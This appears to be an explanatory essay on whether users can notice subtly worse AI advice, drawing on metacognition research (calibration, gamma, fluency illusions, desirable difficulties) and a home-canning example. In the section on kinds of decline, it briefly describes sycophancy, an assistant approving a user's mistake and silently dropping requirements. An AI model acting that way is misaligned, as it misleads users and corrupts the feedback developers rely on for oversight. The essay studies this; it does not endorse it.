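# Can Users Tell When AI Guidance Is Subtly Worse? Metacognitive Monitoring and User-Perceived Quality as a Safety Signal

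## What would it mean for a user to notice that an assistant has got worse?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give advice on cooking, software, medicine and much else, often to people who cannot check it. Their developers collect data on user-perceived quality, which is what users report or reveal about an assistant through ratings, thumbs up or down, complaints and continued use. Developers use these data as a safety signal when they treat them as evidence of whether a model is behaving acceptably. How reliable that signal is depends partly on metacognitive monitoring, a person's running judgment of how well they are learning, understanding or performing. People base this judgment on cues, which are observable features, such as ease of reading or a confident tone, from which they infer quality they cannot observe directly. The psychologist John Flavell popularised the wider term,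 metacognition, in the late 1970s, and Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, applied it to prompting an assistant and judging its output. Whether users can notice a decline matters in practice because some deployed assistants have got worse.

Suppose someone asks how to can green beans. One answer is to pack the jars, load them into a pressure canner, vent the air for ten minutes, and then follow the pressure and time in a current, tested guide. Another has the same packing instructions but replaces the pressure canner with three hours of boiling in a large covered pot. Both answers have numbered steps and a confident tone. The boiling-water version may be more appealing because it needs no special equipment.

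It could also kill, because green beans are a low-acid food, and the US food regulator, the FDA, warns that boiling-water canners do not protect such foods against botulism. According to *home canning*, an archived safety page, the bacterium responsible forms spores that survive hours of boiling, then grows and produces toxin inside the closed jar at room temperature. Pressure solves the problem, unlike longer boiling, because it raises the temperature at which water boils, as UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural advice service, explains. According to *Home-Canned Foods*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin. The asker therefore cannot detect it by checking the jars. If a batch contains no live spores, the beans will be fine, and the asker will probably think better of the assistant. The asker lacks ground-truth feedback,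 meaning that nobody tells them afterwards what the right answer was.

### Three separate judgments

Once the jars have cooled, the home canner may think "I have learned this", "I did this task well" and "this adviser is reliable". These thoughts tend to occur together, but they are about different things, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right.

"I have learned this" is a judgment of learning: a prediction, made during or after study, of how likely one is to remember the material or be able to use it later. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory version in which people memorise pairs of faces and names, then rate their chance of retrieving each name when they see the face. A canner who followed the boiling-water recipe could make an accurate judgment of learning by correctly predicting that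 they will remember the recipe next summer.

"I did this task well" is a judgment about the work just finished. The canner is right that they carried out every step as written, but wrong that the food is safe. An assistant widens the gap between following the steps and getting a good result, because the result depends partly on the assistant's competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) argues for distinguishing four quantities: the output a person produces, their underlying understanding, the accuracy of their confidence, and the ability they believe they have. A novice's output can look like an expert's even when the novice's understanding hasn't changed.

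A user who judges an adviser reliable is judging something outside themselves, so Tankelevitch and colleagues treat only self-confidence as metacognitive. They treat confidence in the system separately but expect the two to interact. The two plausibly interact because a person who cannot check the advice has little to go on except how easily they followed it and how well things seemed to turn out. Users also have more or less confidence in their own ability to evaluate what the assistant produces. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) summarises a survey in which Lee and colleagues asked about this separately from confidence in the AI and confidence in doing the task unaided.

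A user who clicks thumbs-up may mean that the explanation was clear, that the job got done, or that they trust the source, and the click is the same in each case. Only trust in the source bears directly on the assistant's quality, and it reflects how good the user thinks the assistant is, not whether it has got worse. To notice a decline, a user has to remember how good the assistant used to be or have an older answer to compare with the new one.

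### From flaw to safety signal

Before a developer can learn of a decline from its users, five things have to happen.

1. **The flaw leaves a cue.** Something the user could observe must differ from what a good answer would have produced. Whether it does depends on who is looking: to an experienced canner, "green beans" and "boiling water" in the same recipe are cue enough.
2. **The user attends to it.** A person who skims for the cooking time may pass over a step that would have puzzled them on a slower reading.
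3. **The user blames the assistant.** Poor results have many possible causes. Tankelevitch and colleagues list several that a user has to tell apart: an unclear prompt, the wrong settings, a system that is generally weak at the task, and plain bad luck, since the same prompt can produce different outputs. Users may also blame themselves, as novices did in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) when they could not carry out an assistant's faulty software instructions.
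4. **The user reports it.** Closing the window is easier than filing a complaint.
5. **Someone separates the report from ordinary grumbling.** People complain about assistants that have not changed, too.

This makes a user's silence hard to interpret. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible when the user "gave no overt indication that there was a problem". That includes both users who saw nothing wrong and users who noticed the problem and left. They call a conversation that stops with the user's goal unmet a "walkaway", but the transcript can't show what the user was thinking.

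Each step passes on only part of what reaches it, so the losses multiply. In an invented example, an update adds 1,000 wrong answers a day, and 40 percent of them contain a cue that the reader could use. If half of those readers attend to the cue, half of those who do blame the assistant, and a tenth of those who blame it complain, the developer receives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 extra complaints a day. If 500 complaints arrive on a normal day, chance alone moves the total up or down by about 22 (the square root of 500, assuming that complaints arrive independently), so nobody would notice ten more.

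Over 30 days, however, there are 300 extra complaints on a base of 15,000, where chance variation is about 122, so an analyst who knew the base rate well would have some reason to investigate. A large population of users can therefore make up for a weak link, provided that complaints have not shifted for some other reason. But if a link is missing, as when the flaw leaves no cue for anyone who receives it, the product is zero however many people use the assistant.

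### Kinds of degradation

How much of this chain is likely to hold depends first on what kind of decline has occurred. The canning question can illustrate five.

| Kind of decline | In the canning case | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or garbled text | The assistant declines to discuss canning, or produces broken sentences | The failure itself, at once |
| Shorter or forgetful answers | The recipe comes without its usual explanation, or the assistant asks again for an altitude the user has already given | A difference from earlier answers |
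| Plausible error | Boiling water takes the place of pressure | Nothing, without outside knowledge or a bad result that points back to the advice |
| Omission | The recipe specifies a pressure canner and leaves out venting | Nothing on the page; the user must know what belongs there |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | The user suggests boiling the jars for longer, and the assistant approves | Approval, which looks like confirmation |

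Subtle degradation is a drop in the correctness or usefulness of advice that leaves its tone, length and apparent completeness roughly unchanged. It can take the form of plausible errors, omissions or agreement with the user. Refusals and much shorter answers are not subtle, although a user may see brevity as an improvement.

Even attentive readers find omissions hard to notice, because they focus on what is there. Potts and Sudhof describe a user who corrects a factual error but does not notice that the assistant has silently dropped one of their requirements. They also describe a "silent mismatch", where the assistant competently answers a different question from the one the user had in mind. Users are somewhat more likely to notice an error in a longer conversation, because the assistant may contradict it a few turns later.

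Agreeing with a user's mistake is a form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Unlike an ordinary error, this kind of error can itself make an answer more pleasant. Users who judge answers by how pleasant they are could then rate the assistant higher as it gets worse, which would wrongly suggest to the developer that it had improved.

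Users also notice different problems at different times. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge clothing before purchase, a restaurant meal after eating it, and "credence goods" perhaps never, because they lack the expertise. An assistant's advice can fall into any of these categories. Users can spot a garbled reply before acting on it, and they find out that a menu option doesn't exist when they look for it, but they may never discover what is wrong with the boiling-water recipe. Complaint counts will therefore reflect how visible a problem is as well as how serious it is, and a harmless refusal can easily draw more complaints than a dangerous recipe.

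### Measuring whether people notice

Psychologists measure the accuracy of people's judgments in two main ways, which can give opposite verdicts on the same person.

Calibration is how closely average confidence matches average accuracy, and its simplest measure is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. If a user rates ten answers as 80 percent likely to be right on average, and six are right, the user is overconfident by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. A negative difference means underconfidence. Educational researchers call this measure a bias score, as in *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring*. A user can become overconfident just because the assistant gets worse. If a user keeps expecting nine right answers in ten and the assistant drops from nine to seven, the user goes from well calibrated to 20 points overconfident.

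Relative accuracy is whether a person gives higher ratings to the items that really are better, whatever their average confidence. The usual measure is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. It takes pairs of items and asks whether the ratings put them in the right order. A pair is concordant (C) if the better item has the higher rating and discordant (D) if the worse one does:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose a user rates four answers at 90, 70, 60 and 30 percent likely to be right, and the answers rated 90 and 60 are right. Four pairs contain one right answer and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in three of them (90 against 70, 90 against 30, 60 against 30) and the lower rating in one (60 against 70). Gamma is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A value of +1 means perfect ordering, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means wrong answers tend to get higher ratings.

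The same user's mean confidence is 62.5 percent and their mean accuracy is 50 percent, so they are 12.5 points overconfident. Subtracting 20 points from every rating would make them 7.5 points underconfident without changing gamma. Conversely, Pournaghdali and colleagues give the example of a participant who correctly estimates that they got 75 percent of the items right but is mistaken about which ones.

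Relative accuracy is more valuable than calibration to a developer hoping to learn from ratings. An overconfident user's ratings are still useful if they are lower for bad answers, while a perfectly calibrated user's ratings are not useful if they bear no relation to which answers are good. Calibration still matters to users, who have to decide how far to rely on the assistant.

Gamma has weaknesses that matter for real rating data. It ignores ties, so it can't be computed for a user who gives every answer five stars. *The Relationship between Dispositional Mindfulness and Relative Accuracy of Judgments of Learning* drops such participants from the analysis. Coarse scales create more ties and can distort gamma. In *New improved gamma*, Higham and Higham (2018) use one hypothetical set of 50 judgments and get 0.904 when they sort the ratings into ten bins and 0.932 when they use only two,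 which is all a thumbs-up button has. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, add that gamma shifts with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. A difference in gamma between two groups may therefore come from how generously they rate rather than how well they tell good answers from bad ones.

A hit is a report that the assistant has got worse when it has, and a false alarm is the same report when it has not. Fleming and Lau use these terms differently, for high confidence in one's own right and wrong answers respectively. Suppose a user asks 20 questions a week and, improbably, recognises every wrong answer. The assistant gets 5 percent of answers wrong until an update doubles the rate to 10 percent, and the user complains in any week with two or more errors. If errors are independent, the hit rate is 61 percent of the weeks after the update, and the false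 alarm rate is 26 percent of the weeks before it.

A more patient user, who waits for a third error, reduces false alarms to 8 percent but also reduces hits to 32 percent. Both users spot errors equally well and differ only in how readily they complain, so we cannot judge how discerning a group of users is from the number of complaints alone. False alarms can also outnumber hits when the assistant is rarely in its worse state. If it is in that state for 10 weeks out of 100, the two-error rule yields about 6 hits and 24 false alarms, so four in five complaints concern an assistant that has not changed.

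## How do people judge whether they have understood something, and how accurate are they?

Before users can report that an assistant has got worse, they must judge that something is wrong. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge their own knowledge, mostly by asking students to memorise words and predict which ones they will remember. Memorising words is simpler than taking advice, but these experiments help explain why people can feel confident with little reason.

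### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided mental activity into two levels. The object level is the activity itself, such as memorising a name or following a sentence. The meta level contains a model of how that activity is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which a person starts, continues or stops the activity.

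A student revising for an exam decides how well they need to know each item, then keeps studying it and judging how well they know it until they think they have reached that level. Someone reading an assistant's answer probably does much the same, rereading it until it seems clear enough to act on.

This process can fail because people stop studying when they think they know enough, whether or not they do. Nelson and Narens describe an earlier experiment in which students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. The students later recalled only 49 percent of the items.

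Nelson and Narens proposed studying people's reports about themselves as an optics specialist studies a telescope, by working out what the reports show correctly and what they distort. Researchers can study user ratings in the same way, by finding out which features of an answer raise or lower them.

### Inferring knowledge from cues

A standard experiment on judgments of learning has five steps.

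1. The participant studies a list of word pairs, such as ocean–tree, for a few seconds each.
2. After each pair, the participant rates from 0 to 100 how likely they are to recall the second word when they see the first.
3. There is a gap, sometimes as short as a minute, which the participant may spend on an unrelated task.
4. The participant sees each first word alone and tries to supply the second.
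5. The researchers compare ratings with recall. They use averages to measure calibration, and usually gamma to measure relative accuracy.

People are moderately accurate at judging whether they have understood something. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that they use cues to infer how strong each memory is, rather than sensing it directly. This account is known as cue utilization.

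Koriat grouped the cues by where they come from. Intrinsic cues belong to the material, so a related pair such as lips–kiss looks easier than an unrelated pair such as gate–bomb. Extrinsic cues concern how the person studied, such as how many times they saw the pair. Mnemonic cues are internal, such as how familiar an item seems or how quickly it comes to mind. A person may reason from a cue ("I saw this one twice, so I should remember it") or just feel that they know the item, without knowing why.

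In both cases, the accuracy of the judgment depends on how well the cue predicts performance on the test. People who judge by relatedness will be fairly accurate, because related pairs are easier to recall. If they rely on a cue that is unrelated to test performance, their judgments won't be accurate, however confident they feel.

Koriat describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan (1997) in which a cue, whether the items in a pair were related, conflicted with the strength of the memory. Participants studied related pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later recalled more of the unrelated pairs. People who could sense the strength of their memories would be unlikely to make this mistake. There is also evidence that one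 person's ratings moderately predict another person's recall, so part of people's accuracy probably comes from knowing which material is easy rather than from special insight into their own memory.

In Koriat's experiments, people who studied the same list repeatedly became more underconfident on average, so their calibration got worse. But their relative accuracy improved, meaning they got better at telling which words they would recall.

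Cue utilization can mislead people when a source they rely on changes. Suppose an assistant's clear explanations have usually been right and its muddled ones wrong, so a user who judges by clarity does well. If an update then introduces explanations that are clear but wrong, the user will have no reason to judge differently and will be just as confident as before.

### Large print

In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) tested whether type size, which should be irrelevant to memory, affects people's predictions of what they will recall. Twenty students studied 36 words, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point type, and rated their confidence in recalling each one. They then spent about five minutes writing down the names of US states before trying to recall the words. The average rating was 48.6 for small words and 60.8 for large ones,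 but the students recalled both kinds about equally well. The gamma correlation with type size was 0.39 for ratings and 0.03 for recall.

Experience with the test reduced students' overall overconfidence but did not teach them that type size was irrelevant. Another 28 students went through the procedure twice, with different words each time. Their average rating fell from 47 on the first list to 32 on the second, while their recall rose from 20 to 23 percent, so their overconfidence shrank from 27 points to 9. They still rated words in large type higher than words in small type.

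Rhodes and Castel then told 54 students that font size does not affect memory and to ignore it. This reduced the gap between ratings of large and small words to 3.6 points. Only 17 of the 54 said that size had influenced their ratings, but those who denied any influence had still rated large words 3.3 points higher on average, compared with 4.3 points for those who admitted it. People's own reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether presentation sways them.

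People do use better cues when they have them. When the students studied word pairs instead of single words, they gave related pairs an average rating of 74.9 and recalled 85.6 percent of them. They gave unrelated pairs an average rating of 25.7 and recalled 27.5 percent. Type size changed the ratings by only 3.5 points.

Rhodes and Castel attributed the effect of type size to processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read, follow or recall. They argued that large words are easier to read, and that people take this ease as a sign that they will remember them. Mistaking ease of processing for learning, understanding or correctness is called an illusion of fluency. In support, Rhodes and Castel found that type size did not affect ratings when alternating capitals and small letters, as in "PiAnO", made the words harder to read. Later research found that large type does help memory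 slightly, but people still give it far too much weight.

### Judging an answer while looking at it

People also misjudge what they know when the answer is in front of them. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, compare this to the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. In a study they cite, people tapped out the rhythm of a familiar song and guessed how often listeners would name it. The tappers, who could hardly avoid hearing the tune in their heads, expected a success rate of about 50 percent, but the actual rate was below 3 percent.

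Koriat and Bjork tested whether something similar happens during study, using pairs of words with a much stronger association in one direction than the other. "Kittens" makes most people think of "cats", but the reverse is rare. Both orders look equally sensible when the words are side by side. At the test, however, a person who sees "cats" alone has to recall "kittens" from among many other associations. Twenty students studied pairs in both orders, along with unrelated pairs.

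| Type of pair | Average predicted recall (%) | Average actual recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, such as kittens–cats | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| Backward, such as cats–kittens | 75.7 | 60.3 |
| Unrelated | 37.3 | 24.3 |

The students were almost perfectly calibrated on the forward pairs but 15 points overconfident on the backward ones. Koriat and Bjork call this foresight bias. It arises when the answer brings out a connection that will be much less obvious once the answer is gone. They stress that seeing the answer does not always cause the bias, and that it is different from general overconfidence.

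An assistant's explanation may do this too. It shows the question, the steps and the conclusion on one screen, and each step seems to follow from the last. A reader may feel able to work through a similar problem alone, and only find out that they can't when they try.

But in a later paper, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied* (2006), Koriat and Bjork reduced foresight bias by giving people experience of the test, and also by having them wait before judging.

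### Waiting before judging

Waiting before judging can greatly improve relative accuracy. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) had people judge some word pairs straight after studying them and others several minutes later. Gamma between judgments and recall averaged about 0.38 for immediate judgments and 0.90 for delayed ones. This means people put about 69 and 95 percent of the usable pairs of items in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rhodes and Tauber (2011) combined 112 comparisons in a meta-analysis and found that delay improved relative accuracy by 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect.

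The usual explanation is that an answer someone has just read is still in short-term memory, so it seems well learned whether or not it will last. After a few minutes, the person has to retrieve it from long-term memory, as they will in the test, so whether they succeed is a good cue to how they will do. The advantage of delaying the judgment appears only if the person sees the first word alone when judging. Showing the answer again takes away the need to retrieve it. *When Memory and Metamemory Align* (Hughes and Thomas, 2022) adds that study methods that made the answers easier to retrieve also made delayed judgments more accurate.

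Some of the improvement may be an artefact, however, because making a delayed judgment can itself affect later recall. Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, pointed out that such a judgment is also a practice test. A person who sees "ocean" and silently recalls "tree" gives the pair a high rating, but retrieving the word also makes it easier to recall later. If the person can't recall the word, they give a low rating and get no such benefit.

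Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008), in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, describe how this could make a wrong judgment look right. Suppose someone knows pair A slightly better than pair B but happens to retrieve only B when making the judgment. They rate B higher, and because retrieving B also strengthened their memory of it, they recall B but not A in the test. This counts as a correct prediction when gamma is calculated, even though the person was wrong about which pair they had learned better.

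They also imagine someone who knows exactly how likely they are to recall each of 60 words, with the chances spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. This person's gamma is still only about 0.85, because they will sometimes recall a word with a 20 percent chance and forget one with an 80 percent chance. A score of 0.90 from ordinary students therefore looks suspiciously high. People also use the ends of the rating scale more after a delay. Weaver and Kelemen (1997), in *Judgments of Learning at Delays*, used simulations to show that this accounts for some of the rise in gamma.

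The effect is probably not all artefact. Rhodes and Tauber found that delayed judgments improved recall by only 0.08 standard deviations on average, though even a small benefit could inflate gamma if it went to the items people had just retrieved. Dunlosky and Nelson (1994) provide stronger evidence that waiting gives people real information about how well they have learned. They had people learn some words by forming mental images and others by repeating them. Delayed judgments were higher for the words learned through imagery, which is the better method, while immediate judgments did not differ between the two.

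The home canner from the previous section could use this by closing the window and trying to explain the recipe from memory, though that would test only how well they had learned it.

### Judging what one reads

Following written advice is more like reading a text than memorising word pairs, and people judge their understanding of texts less accurately than their memory for word pairs. In a typical experiment, participants read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, for example on a five-point scale, and then take a test on all of them. According to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026), the average gamma between ratings and scores is usually about 0.25 to 0.27. At 0.27, readers put about 64 percent of the usable pairs of texts in the right order, which is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.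 Some studies of children have found gammas of zero or below.

Readers can judge their understanding more accurately if they have to reconstruct the text first. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes experiments in which readers waited after reading, wrote keywords that captured the essence of each text, and then rated their understanding. Gamma rose to about 0.70 in adults and 0.40 in sixth-graders. The adult figure comes from Thiede and colleagues (2003), who also let people choose what to study again. Those who had written keywords after a delay made better choices and scored higher on the final test.

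Delay alone seems to improve the accuracy of people's judgments much less for texts than for word pairs. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (2023), gamma for delayed judgments was only 0.16. It was 0.21 for people who first spent about 20 seconds trying to recall the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A likely reason delay helps less with texts is that someone trying to recall the second word of a pair either remembers it or doesn't, while someone trying to recall a text nearly always remembers something and may mistake this for understanding.

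Readers may also rely on the wrong cues. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (2025) separates judgments based on comprehension from those based on more superficial cues, such as the length of a text, its vocabulary, or how familiar and interesting the topic is. Poor readers have a further problem, according to a theory discussed in *How sure am I?* (2026). If they have not built a coherent picture of what a text describes, they lack the internal feedback needed to notice this. They are also less likely to reread, so poor monitoring weakens their control over their reading.

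### Missing errors on the page

A low gamma shows that readers are poor at ranking their understanding of different texts, but not whether they would notice that one was wrong. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested this by planting contradictions in short texts. Readers often missed them and still rated their understanding as high, even when told to look for contradictions. Glenberg and colleagues called this the "illusion of knowing". *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* (2018) groups it with several related illusions and gives poor calibration as their most common cause, though this nearly restates the problem.

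Readers need no outside knowledge to catch a contradiction, because both statements are on the page. The finding therefore implies that readers may not become suspicious of an assistant's advice even when the assistant contradicts itself.

Readers can also miss an error that conflicts with something they know. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson (1981) first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" with four such questions. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that people with the relevant knowledge still gave the expected answer 52.3 percent of the time. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the beginning of a statement ("Moses took two animals...") and asked whether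 it was true or false, which reduced the rate to 26.5 percent.

A common explanation is that people settle for a "good enough" interpretation of a sentence instead of working out its exact meaning. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* applies this to the Moses question and to sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". That sentence sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. The Moses illusion is strongest when the wrong word resembles the right one, as Moses resembles Noah.

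Readers who know the right answer can therefore still miss an error. An experienced canner would probably notice an instruction to boil green beans for three hours, but might miss "water-bath canner" where the recipe should say "pressure canner". The second experiment suggests they would be more likely to catch the mistake in a prominent place, such as the first line, than in the middle of step four.

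### Ease, or beliefs about ease?

Psychologists disagree about why features such as type size affect people's judgments (Blake and Castel, 2018). Rhodes and Castel proposed that large words feel easier to read, but people might instead believe that large print is memorable, without feeling any difference.

Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias*, argued that people predict how well they will remember an item from its fluency, or how easy it is to process now, and largely ignore what will happen later. In their study, type size affected people's predictions but not their recall. Further opportunities to study did affect recall, but people hardly changed their predictions to account for them.

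Mueller and colleagues (2014), in *The Font-Size Effect on Judgments of Learning*, favoured belief over ease of processing as the explanation. Participants were no faster at deciding whether strings of letters were real words when the type was large, which is hard to explain if large type is easier to process. People also gave large words higher ratings when they had been told only the size of the next word, before they could have felt any ease in reading it.

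Later experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically* compares people who believed that easily read words are more memorable with people who believed the reverse. Large type raised ratings by an average of 0.58 standard deviations in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Belief clearly affected the ratings, but it was not the only influence, because the second group would then have rated small words higher.

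Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *How font size affects judgments of learning*, measured fluency and beliefs in the same experiment. Beliefs about how easy particular words were to process helped explain why font size affected judgments of learning, while general beliefs about size and memory changed the strength of that effect. In *How Much Do Metamemory Beliefs Contribute to the Font-Size Effect*, size affected people's general predictions more than their ratings of individual words, possibly because an actual word offers other cues, such as how common it is.

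If fluency makes a reader confident in a smooth but wrong explanation, that confidence should fall when the same explanation is made harder to read, and a warning that polished answers can be wrong should have little effect. If belief is responsible, confidence depends on what the reader thinks polish means. Someone who associates good organisation with competence may be confident after a glance at the layout, but polish should not reassure a reader who expects polished answers to contain mistakes. Both fluency and belief seem to contribute, so a warning would probably help somewhat, as it did in Rhodes and Castel's experiment. On either view, an error lowers the reader's confidence only if it makes the explanation harder to follow or the reader recognises it.

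This is an extrapolation, because the experiments on type size mainly used single words, and the effect may disappear with longer sentences. The experiments also measured how people judged their own memory or understanding, not how they judged an adviser. To trust an explanation, a reader has to infer that it is correct from the fact that it was easy to follow.

People are sometimes more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read. Rhodes and Castel cite an experiment by Reber and Schwarz (1999), whose participants were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text was in an easily readable colour. Oppenheimer (2006) found that people also thought an author more intelligent when the text was in a readable font.

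## Why can worse teaching feel better?

Teaching is a form of guidance that researchers can check by asking learners how much they think they have learned and then testing them. In several well-known experiments, learners thought they had learned more from the method that taught them less. Universities have also collected students' ratings of their teachers for decades and use these ratings to decide whom to hire and promote. These ratings are a form of user-perceived quality with a much longer record than ratings of AI assistants.

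### Rereading and self-testing

Most people feel they know a text better after reading it again. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) compared rereading a text with trying to recall it. In the study, 180 students learned a short passage over four sessions. Some read the passage in every session. Others spent either the last session or the last three writing down all they could remember, without feedback. All students then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took a final test five minutes later, and half took it after a week.

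| How students spent the four sessions | Average number of readings | Predicted memory after a week (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes (%) | Recall after a week (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83 | 40 |
| Three reading, one recalling | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78 | 56 |
| One reading, three recalling | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71 | 61 |

The students who only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it a week later, but they remembered the least. Their confidence had some basis, because they did best on the test given after five minutes. But their recall was 52 percent lower after a week than after five minutes, compared with 14 percent lower for students who had spent three sessions recalling the passage. A teacher who compared the methods with a test straight after the lesson would also have concluded that rereading worked better.

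The students also rated how interesting the passage was, and those who had reread it gave the lowest average, 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for those who had recalled it three times. Judging the methods by interest would therefore have favoured the better one, even though the students' answers about memory favoured the worse one.

### Blocked and mixed examples

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, studied how people learn a painter's style from examples. They expected people to learn more from seeing one artist's paintings in a row, because this makes the shared features easier to notice. In their main experiment, 120 students saw six landscapes or skyscapes by each of 12 artists, for three seconds per painting. Six artists' paintings appeared in blocks, one artist at a time, and the other six artists' paintings were mixed together. The students then saw new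 paintings and picked the artist from a list.

In the first round of the test, they identified 61 percent of the paintings by artists they had studied in mixed order, but only 35 percent of those by artists they had studied in blocks. The figures were almost the same, 59 and 36 percent, in another experiment where each of 72 students studied the paintings in only one of the two orders.

After the test, Kornell and Bjork asked the 120 students which order had helped them more. Although 78 percent had done better with mixed order, 78 percent said blocks had been at least as good.

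These students had ground-truth feedback, since the computer showed them the right artist after every mistake. But to work out which order was better, they also had to remember which artists they had seen in which order. When Kornell and Bjork asked 28 of them to do this, they recalled the order correctly for 74 percent of the artists shown in mixed order but only 55 percent of those shown in blocks. Guessing would have given 50 percent. They therefore had little chance of connecting their mistakes with the method that had caused them. *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions* (Yan, Bjork and Bjork, 2016) likewise reports that learners tend to keep believing blocks work better even after they have performed better with mixing.

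### Active classes and fluent lecturers

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran a similar comparison with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In one class, the instructor solved problems while the students listened and filled in the answers on a handout. In the other, the students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions. Every student had one class of each kind, on different topics, and the two instructors swapped methods between topics. After each class, the students said how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the class materials.

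Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class scored higher than about 68 percent of students in the lecture, but rated their own learning lower than about 71 percent of those students rated theirs.

The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active class more disjointed than the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. In the survey, students who thought the instructor was effective tended to feel they had learned more. Further interviews showed that students mainly used "effective" to mean clear, well organised and smooth.

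Smoother delivery can raise confidence even when the teaching method stays the same. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2013), who showed people one of two versions of a short recorded lecture. One version had a fluent speaker, and in the other the speaker avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. People who watched the less fluent version expected to remember less, but they recalled just as much. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

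However, active classes do not always feel worse. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a trial modelled partly on the Harvard one, with 146 second-year medical students. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test after the interactive session than after the lecture, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. The interactive session probably involved less struggle than the physics class. Students discussed each multiple-choice question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, and they had done team-based learning the year before.

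Even in this trial, the feeling of learning did not reliably show who had benefited. Students with above-average grades felt they had learned 0.48 standard deviations more in the interactive session, but their scores rose by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. Students with lower grades made most of the gain in scores, yet their feeling of learning did not rise significantly more than their classmates' did.

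Evidence from ordinary teaching is closer to the Harvard result. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. This is a correlation, and the courses may have differed in other ways. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to a hands-on or a more conventional statistics workshop. Students in the hands-on workshop showed more knowledge and confidence but did not rate their workshop more highly. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

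### Ease now, performance later

Learners in these experiments judged a lesson by how easy it felt, while the researchers measured what the learners could do afterwards. In Koriat's cue-utilization theory, ease is a cue people use to judge their own learning, and it misleads them when whatever makes a lesson easier also makes it less effective. Rereading is easy because the words are on the page, but it gives no practice in recalling them. A lecture is easy to follow because the lecturer does the hard part, which the students later have to do themselves. An AI tutor that hands over complete solutions might seem helpful for the same reason.

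Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make learning harder at the time but improve it in the long run. Learners may mistake the extra effort for a sign that they are not learning, which is how Deslauriers and colleagues explain the physics students' ratings. Kirk-Johnson et al. (2019) also studied this mistake in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*.

The mistake is hard to correct because learners feel the ease at once, while the test comes later or not at all. The physics students took their test only minutes later, at the end of the class, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the students in the lecture had seen every solution but had not found out whether they could produce one. Koriat and Bjork similarly found that people misjudge what they know when the answer is in front of them.

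A simple model shows when judging by ease will work. Suppose that lessons differ in clarity, C, and in how much useful effort they demand, D. Clarity makes a lesson easier and improves later performance, while useful effort makes it harder but also improves later performance:

ease = C − D

later performance = C + D

If clarity and useful effort vary independently, the correlation between ease and later performance is

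(variance of C − variance of D) / (variance of C + variance of D)

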